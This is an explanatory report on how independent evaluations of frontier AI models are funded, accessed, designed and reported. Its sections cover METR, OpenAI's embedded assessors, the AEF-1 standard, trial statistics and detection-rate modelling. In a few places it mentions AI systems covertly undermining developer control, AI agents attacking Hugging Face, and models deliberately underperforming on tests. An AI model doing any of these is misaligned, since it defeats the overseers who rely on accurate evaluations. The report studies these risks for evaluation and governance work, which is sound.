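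When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This result does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different selections of problems. But the undisclosed funding and access gave people reason to doubt OpenAI's score, which may have been genuine. The suspected bias was upwards because OpenAI was advertising mathematical ability. If OpenAI had instead been trying to show that a model was below a threshold, access to the questions could have helped it choose ones that the model would fail.

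Readers could easily trace the late disclosure from the dates of the paper's versions. An oral promise leaves no such record, so an agreement about test questions should be in writing, and the evaluator should publish it with the first results.

### Free access without payment

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts access to unreleased models and free computing power. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

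On a favourable reading, free computing power is part of the test rather than a reward for it. A safety inspector doesn't pay a factory for the electricity used in an inspection, and METR can't use tokens to pay salaries. METR has also published conclusions that its hosts would not have chosen, such as its finding that Anthropic's Risk Report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

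On an unfavourable reading, access is worth more to METR than a fee would be. METR's influence depends partly on seeing the most capable models early, and only a handful of companies have them, so lost access would be harder to replace than a lost customer. Free computing power also leaves more of METR's donations for other things. For example, an evaluator with a $10 million budget plus $3 million of free computing would get 23% of its resources from developers, even though its accounts would show no payment from them.

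METR's critical reports are good evidence against the strongest version of this worry, that METR simply tells companies what they want to hear. They are weaker evidence about the questions METR decided not to ask, because those questions produced no reports to compare. The computing credits are the easier problem to fix, since donors could pay for them or METR could publish their value, but donors can't buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses.

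Developers can also influence what evaluators publish, even without paying them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. METR's work at Anthropic involved similar restrictions.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the developer's safeguards work in practice. Embedded assessors work inside the company, much as inspectors do at nuclear plants. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like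 access".

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The agreements mainly cover alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and the safeguards around it, not capabilities such as hacking. Their terms still matter for capability tests because METR and Apollo Research also run such tests and depend on the same companies for access.

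| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
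| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team at OpenAI will look at training, evaluations and internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

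According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

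Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is similarly open about its conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve each member of its team. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those could include OpenAI's most capable models, so the public report may omit the team's more worrying findings. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce will also list which requests for access OpenAI approved and refused, which will show readers where OpenAI limited the assessment's scope.

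Critics argue that these terms break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow assignments and couldn't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four could really talk to employees, who help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised OpenAI's power to approve team members. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

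OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally.

The critics are right about the promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI's better defence is that the assessors will see raw model reasoning, training records and internal tests that outsiders have rarely been able to examine. Even a narrow assessment can find a serious problem, though it can't rule out problems outside its scope.

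Who chooses the interviewees matters even if the company acts in good faith. Suppose 5 of 200 relevant employees know about a serious fault. An assessor who interviews 20 of the 200 at random has a 41% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If the company instead picks 20 people for their knowledge of the agreed topic, and the fault lies just outside that topic, the chance may be close to zero.

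By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a firm answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Because Apollo has the right to describe its limits publicly, readers of an inconclusive report will know that the restrictions may be to blame.

### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside collaboration on safety.

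In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the news site The Information. They warn that colleagues can no longer tell where the limits are. Balesni later wrote that, in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more.

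Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the three shared and what rules applied. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Whoever is right, if employees believe that a helpful conversation with an assessor could get them fired, they will say less, and the assessor's report will show fewer problems than it should.

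Clear written rules would help under either account. OpenAI could tell employees what they may discuss with assessors and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. It could also let assessors report to the board how many employees declined to speak. A sharp rise in that number after a dismissal would be a warning, though the number wouldn't show why people declined.

### AEF-1 and its critics

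The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. One condition is that the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The standard also includes a checklist for disclosing time, access and conflicts of interest. It made SecureBio's four-day test easy to compare with the recommended 20 days.

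In September, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories call for evaluators to be independent of AI companies and to have full control over what they write. They want companies to embed several evaluators with different views, limit redactions to a fixed period and specific grounds, and protect evaluators from retaliation. They also want evaluators to have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

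Transluce's chief executive signed that letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall well short of it. Transluce may have reasonably judged that accepting limited access was the best way to get more later. Still, the episode shows how little power even a prominent evaluator has when the developer can choose another evaluator or none.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 also leaves large gaps. Its checklist covers evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but does not specifically cover a job that ended the month before, earlier consulting or a pending job offer. Scientific journals commonly ask about such ties over several years, and *PNAS* uses 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, one evaluator had been discussing a job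 with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No".

Bak-Coleman found that case through METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. The gap was in the checklist, and adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would close it with almost no effort.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar a competitor from doing so, although a competitor's stake must be disclosed. Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI's models, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025, though he does not claim that Anthropic controls it. A competitor's influence could lead an evaluator to exaggerate the danger rather than understate it. The forum's September letter is stricter than its standard on this point, because it says that AI companies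 in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators.

He also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with future access, since an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. This is the hardest objection to answer, because a form that records an evaluator's contract can't show that hope. People involved with the forum had responded to his earlier criticism by directing him to AEF-1. The letter concedes that standards like it need "far more work", and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Such funding would let an evaluator keep paying its staff, but the developer could still decline to invite it back.

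### Changing who chooses, pays and publishes

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at the spending levels they cite. Assessors would also rotate between companies. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

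With a pooled fund, an evaluator's income no longer depends on satisfying one developer. The fund doesn't guarantee access, though, so a developer could pay its share and still give the evaluator only four days to test. The industry could also influence the fund, particularly if an industry body provides the first money, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest. They want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with representatives from civil society as well as industry.

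Random assignment stops developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. In the earlier example, the share of critical reports would stay at 40% in every round instead of falling to 24%. But random assignment needs a large enough pool of qualified evaluators, and NPR reports that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Far fewer can test a model's abilities in, say, advanced virology. A newly assigned evaluator also has to learn the developer's systems, which takes time that a returning evaluator could spend on testing.

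Cooling-off periods deal with job moves, and OpenAI's published protocols have a section on them. A simple version would bar people from evaluating a former employer for two years. If an evaluator with 30 staff hires six people a year from one developer, this rule would keep 12 employees off that developer's evaluations at any time, and they may be the ones who know its systems best. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology have a less restrictive rule for their guideline panels, which lets members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could let former employees of the developer explain its systems while others write the conclusions.

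Evaluators' publication rights protect findings they have already made. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators disclose them. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but evaluators who publish after the fix should still report what they first found. Their agreement with the developer could also set a deadline after which they can publish anything that doesn't endanger security or privacy. Otherwise, the developer could delay a report until it no longer matters.

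Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are funded by taxpayers, so they don't need developers' money or credits. But they still need developers' cooperation, because participation in outside assessment is largely voluntary, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. A public evaluator may also feel pressure from a government that wants its AI industry to grow. The legal power to demand access to a model and enough time to test it would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers, but not the political pressure.

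Some laws now address part of this problem. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. As quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, it also makes them "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". But auditing compliance with the law is different from testing whether the developer measured a dangerous capability correctly. And if the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement has the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat.

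California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and people could report misconduct. A register alone would not change who chooses or pays the auditor. But a regulator could assign auditors from it at random and use the complaints to help decide whose work to check first.

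## Choosing between remedies that conflict

An evaluator that works inside an AI company can see data that outsiders can't, but it needs the company's goodwill to stay there. A group with no ties to the company could judge the evaluator's report, but it couldn't tell what the report left out. Many other remedies conflict like this, so evaluators have to decide which errors matter most for the decision at hand.

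Private test questions limit contamination, but outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that readers could not tell whether these questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. It recommends publishing one example, with any dangerous details removed. One example would show readers what kind of question the test uses and would do little damage if models trained on it, but outsiders still couldn't check the other 32 questions for wrong answers.

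Harder tasks leave models more room to improve, but they take experts longer, so evaluators can include fewer of them. With 1,200 hours in total, three experts could each attempt ten 40-hour tasks or a hundred 4-hour tasks. For a model that succeeds half the time, the measured success rate would typically be off by about 16 percentage points with ten tasks and 5 points with a hundred, due to chance alone.

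Long trials are more realistic but harder to control. Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to novices' success rate after one week of practice and 20 points after eight. If 5% of the control arm secretly uses AI in a one-week trial and 30% does in an eight-week trial, the measured gains will be 9.5 and 14 points. The longer trial understates the true effect by more, but it gives a better estimate of what a patient attacker would gain. Long trials also lose participants. In the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures.

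Preventing contamination can make a trial less realistic. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging apps, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. This kept out unrecorded help, but a novice outside the trial could post a question. They also gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to arms. This kept the comparison fair, but it taught the control arm to use the tool they were supposed to avoid.

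Romero-Severson and colleagues want laboratory tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', a significant result would take five successes in the AI arm if nobody in the control arm finished, and 13 if five people did. A very hard task is therefore good for ruling a capability in but, because of the floor effect, poor for ruling one out.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also want the task to resemble what an attacker would do, and they expect that finding a task that meets both conditions would take an immense amount of piloting. They suggest making a realistic task harder, for example by limiting the time or mislabelling samples. But an AI system might be unusually good or bad at spotting a mislabelled sample, and the trial would then partly measure that ability.

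Large trials may finish after developers have replaced the model. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published it in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Quick tests can finish before a release, but evaluators may have to run them on an unfinished model, which can differ from the public version. SecureBio, for example, ran four sets of questions on a pre-release checkpoint.

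A late result is still useful if it is positive. If last year's model doubled novices' success rate, this year's probably would too, unless it has stronger safeguards. But this year's model might help novices even if last year's didn't.

### One release decision, three possible studies

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in twelve weeks and has $1.5 million for testing. The developer wants to know whether access to the model would at least double the share of novices who can complete a harmless laboratory procedure, compared with access to the internet alone. If it can't rule that out, it will release the model with stronger safeguards. The prices, times and success rates in this example are invented.

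| | Large novice trial | Small expert trial | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What $1.5 million buys | 150 novices for eight weeks, at $10,000 each | 50 biologists for two weeks, at $30,000 each | 60 computer tasks at $20,000 each, and $300,000 of model runs |
| Time to a result | 20 weeks | 8 weeks | 11 weeks |
| What it could rule in | A doubling of novices' success | A very large gain for experts | The ability to do the tested steps alone |
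| What it could rule out | A doubling, if the control arm does well enough | Only enormous gains for experts | Useful help with the tested steps, if elicitation was thorough |

The novice trial is the most direct way to answer the developer's question. If 20% of the control arm succeeds, a trial with 75 people per arm has a 78% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The stricter 0.5% significance level in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would cut that chance to 47%. If the model makes no difference, the trial has a 56% chance of excluding a doubling with a 95% interval. That chance falls to about 20% if only 6.6% of the control arm succeeds, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. The result would also arrive eight weeks after the release.

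The expert trial would finish in time, but it would reveal little about novices, who may need help with things that every biologist knows. If half of the biologists succeed without AI, 25 per arm are enough to detect a rise to 85%, but not to 75%. Even if both arms did equally well, the confidence interval would include gains of up to about 28 percentage points. The trial would still be the best choice if the developer were mainly worried about a skilled group. If the decision is about novices, a few experts would be more useful for choosing which steps the agent test should cover.

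The agent test can show whether a known obstacle still exists, though it can't measure people's hands-on work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI requested materials sooner than those without it but were about equally likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Once evaluators had built the tasks, they could test a new model on choosing materials within days. If it got 3 of 60 tasks right, its true success rate on such tasks would probably be below 14%, and it would be unlikely to get many novices past that step. A high score would show that the obstacle had gone, but not that novices could complete the procedure.

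The developer could therefore start with a smaller agent test, spending $500,000 on 20 tasks and the runs, and keep the other $1 million in reserve. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model would double novices' success. Suppose also that 90% of models that would do so score above a limit the developer set in advance, and that 40% of models that would not do so also score above it.

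If the model scores below the limit, the probability of a doubling falls to 7%, slightly lower than the 9% that would remain after a non-significant result from the full novice trial. If the model scores above the limit, the probability rises to 49%, and the developer should release the model with the stronger safeguards.

The remaining $1 million would pay for a trial with 50 novices per arm. A significant result would raise the probability of a doubling from 49% to 96%, while a non-significant one would lower it only to 28%. The trial could therefore confirm the danger but would rarely justify removing the safeguards, because even if the model had no effect, the trial would exclude a doubling only about 41% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 130 people per arm and cost $2.6 million.

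The weak point of this plan is the assumption that the agent test catches 90% of dangerous models. If it caught only 55%, a model that scored below the limit would have a 24% chance of doubling novices' success, instead of 7%. Evaluators can estimate the true figure only by running agent tests and novice trials on the same models. Even if nine out of ten models that doubled novices' success had scored above the limit, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught would run from 55% to almost 100%. A slow novice trial is therefore worth running even when it finishes too late to guide decisions about the model it tests, because it helps evaluators judge how far to trust the quick tests of later models.

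### Detecting a threshold too late

A developer has to make this decision again for every new model, so it must also choose which levels of danger to build tests for. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* treats this choice mathematically. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that a model always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the model's true level is T, the probability that the estimate is no higher than y is:

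F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T

Here r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. If r(u) equals k at every level, a model d levels past the threshold goes undetected with probability e^(−kd). With k = 0.5, a model two levels past the threshold goes undetected 37% of the time. With k = 2, that falls to 2%.

The paper's examples use a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at level 5, and models that advance one level per time step. The weaker tests are a quarter as sensitive as the stronger ones.

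| Test coverage | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, very little above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, very little above | 40% | 1.27 steps |

Cutting the weak tests' coverage above level 6 raises the share of crossings that nobody ever detects to 40%. Detection seems faster, since the average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but that average leaves out the undetected crossings. Evaluators who judge their tests by how quickly they caught past dangers could likewise overlook the dangers their tests missed.

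The paper recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current models' estimated level and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current level, they underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last. If they test only around the threshold, they can't see models approaching it, so they may have no safeguards ready when one reaches it. They may also miss harm that models are already causing below the threshold.

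Starting late makes testing more expensive. To keep the chance of missing a crossing below 10%, k multiplied by the number of levels covered past the threshold must be at least 2.3. Tests that cover five levels need k = 0.46, while tests that cover only one need k = 2.3, or five times the sensitivity. Starting late also leaves fewer past results for predicting the next model's level. According to the paper, early funding can keep estimates accurate until models outgrow the tests, when the error suddenly increases. A record of accurate estimates is therefore weak evidence that the tests will work on the next model.

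The exact percentages are only illustrations, because the paper does not fit its model to real evaluations. The formula also treats each test as an independent chance to detect the danger, but many tests could miss it for the same reason, such as an AI system deliberately underperforming or an evaluator using the same poor prompts throughout. The model has no false alarms, so it can't show when extra testing would do more harm than good. The paper also leaves upper bounds on danger to later work, though claims that rule out a danger need them. The case for spreading tests across levels is still sound, because it depends only on evaluators being unsure how fast danger will rise.

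### What better reporting can repair

Readers can't judge how a developer handled these tradeoffs unless the developer describes its tests. AEF-1 covers the conditions in which outside evaluators work, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers what a model report should contain. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's scores, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. In the interpretation group, developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

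A report earns one point, half a point or no points on each criterion, and only information in the report counts. A developer can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report. This keeps the details secret, but readers then have to rely on that body being independent.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. At most 23 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI graders. Of the 23, eight were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving example questions, describing elicitation in full and stating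 concretely which results would have changed the conclusion.

Individual tests scored much lower than this combined best. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No test in Anthropic's report exceeded 11 of 23, and none in Google DeepMind's exceeded 5 of 19. All three scorers had helped write the standard, though they invited the companies to challenge their assessments. Three reports from early 2025 are also poor evidence of what developers publish now.

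In Google DeepMind's case, publishing more would have been enough. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the scorers added published results for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The scorers acknowledged that the virology comparison favoured the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

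OpenAI's case required a better test, because more disclosure would not have been enough. Its report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score on the virology test, 59%, and stated that each question had a single correct choice. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, which required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report knew which format it had used, but they could not have inferred this difference from a test that did not detect it.

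Disclosure also helps outsiders find mistakes in an analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code. But disclosure cannot narrow the interval from a small trial, make a poor proxy task more relevant or remove a conflict of interest.

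The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has found that greater openness does not fix these deeper problems. A company can describe a weakness accurately without correcting it. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that xAI and Z.ai had begun to share more about how they assessed risk, but its reviewers judged that companies did not adequately test whether their results held outside the test setting, and that the companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

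### Failures, warning signs and costs

| Failure | Usual direction of error | Warning sign | Main remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few participants or runs | Either way; often misses real effects | A "no significant difference" result with a wide interval or no stated power | More people, tasks or runs | Money and time; the model may be out of date by the end |
| Unequal expertise | Either way | Arms that differ on a pre-test; "experts" with no stated qualifications | Sort people by skill before assigning them; check graders against known answers | Extra testing; fewer eligible people |
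| Control participants use AI | Understates uplift | Admissions of AI use; logs of visits to AI sites | Supervised rooms and restricted devices | Less realistic and usually shorter trials |
| The model has seen or can find the answers | Overstates capability | Lower scores on new questions; transcripts that show copied answers | Private questions, replaced regularly; transcript review | Outsiders can't easily check the questions |
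| The test is too easy or too hard | Hides differences; often understates capability or uplift | Scores close to the maximum or minimum | Tasks with a wide range of difficulty | Fewer tasks at each level; expensive expert labour |
| Unrecorded human help | Overstates what the system can do alone | Successes reported without the number of attempts or interventions | A log of all help, and repeat runs without it | Staff time and computing power |
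| A developer judges its own results | Towards "below the threshold" | Rules that change after the results are known | A decision rule written in advance | More false alarms and less flexibility |
| An evaluator depends on the developer | Towards the developer's interests | Refused requests, heavy redactions, or critics missing from later tests | Pooled funding, random assignment and a legal right of access | Evaluators who know the developer's systems less well; new laws |
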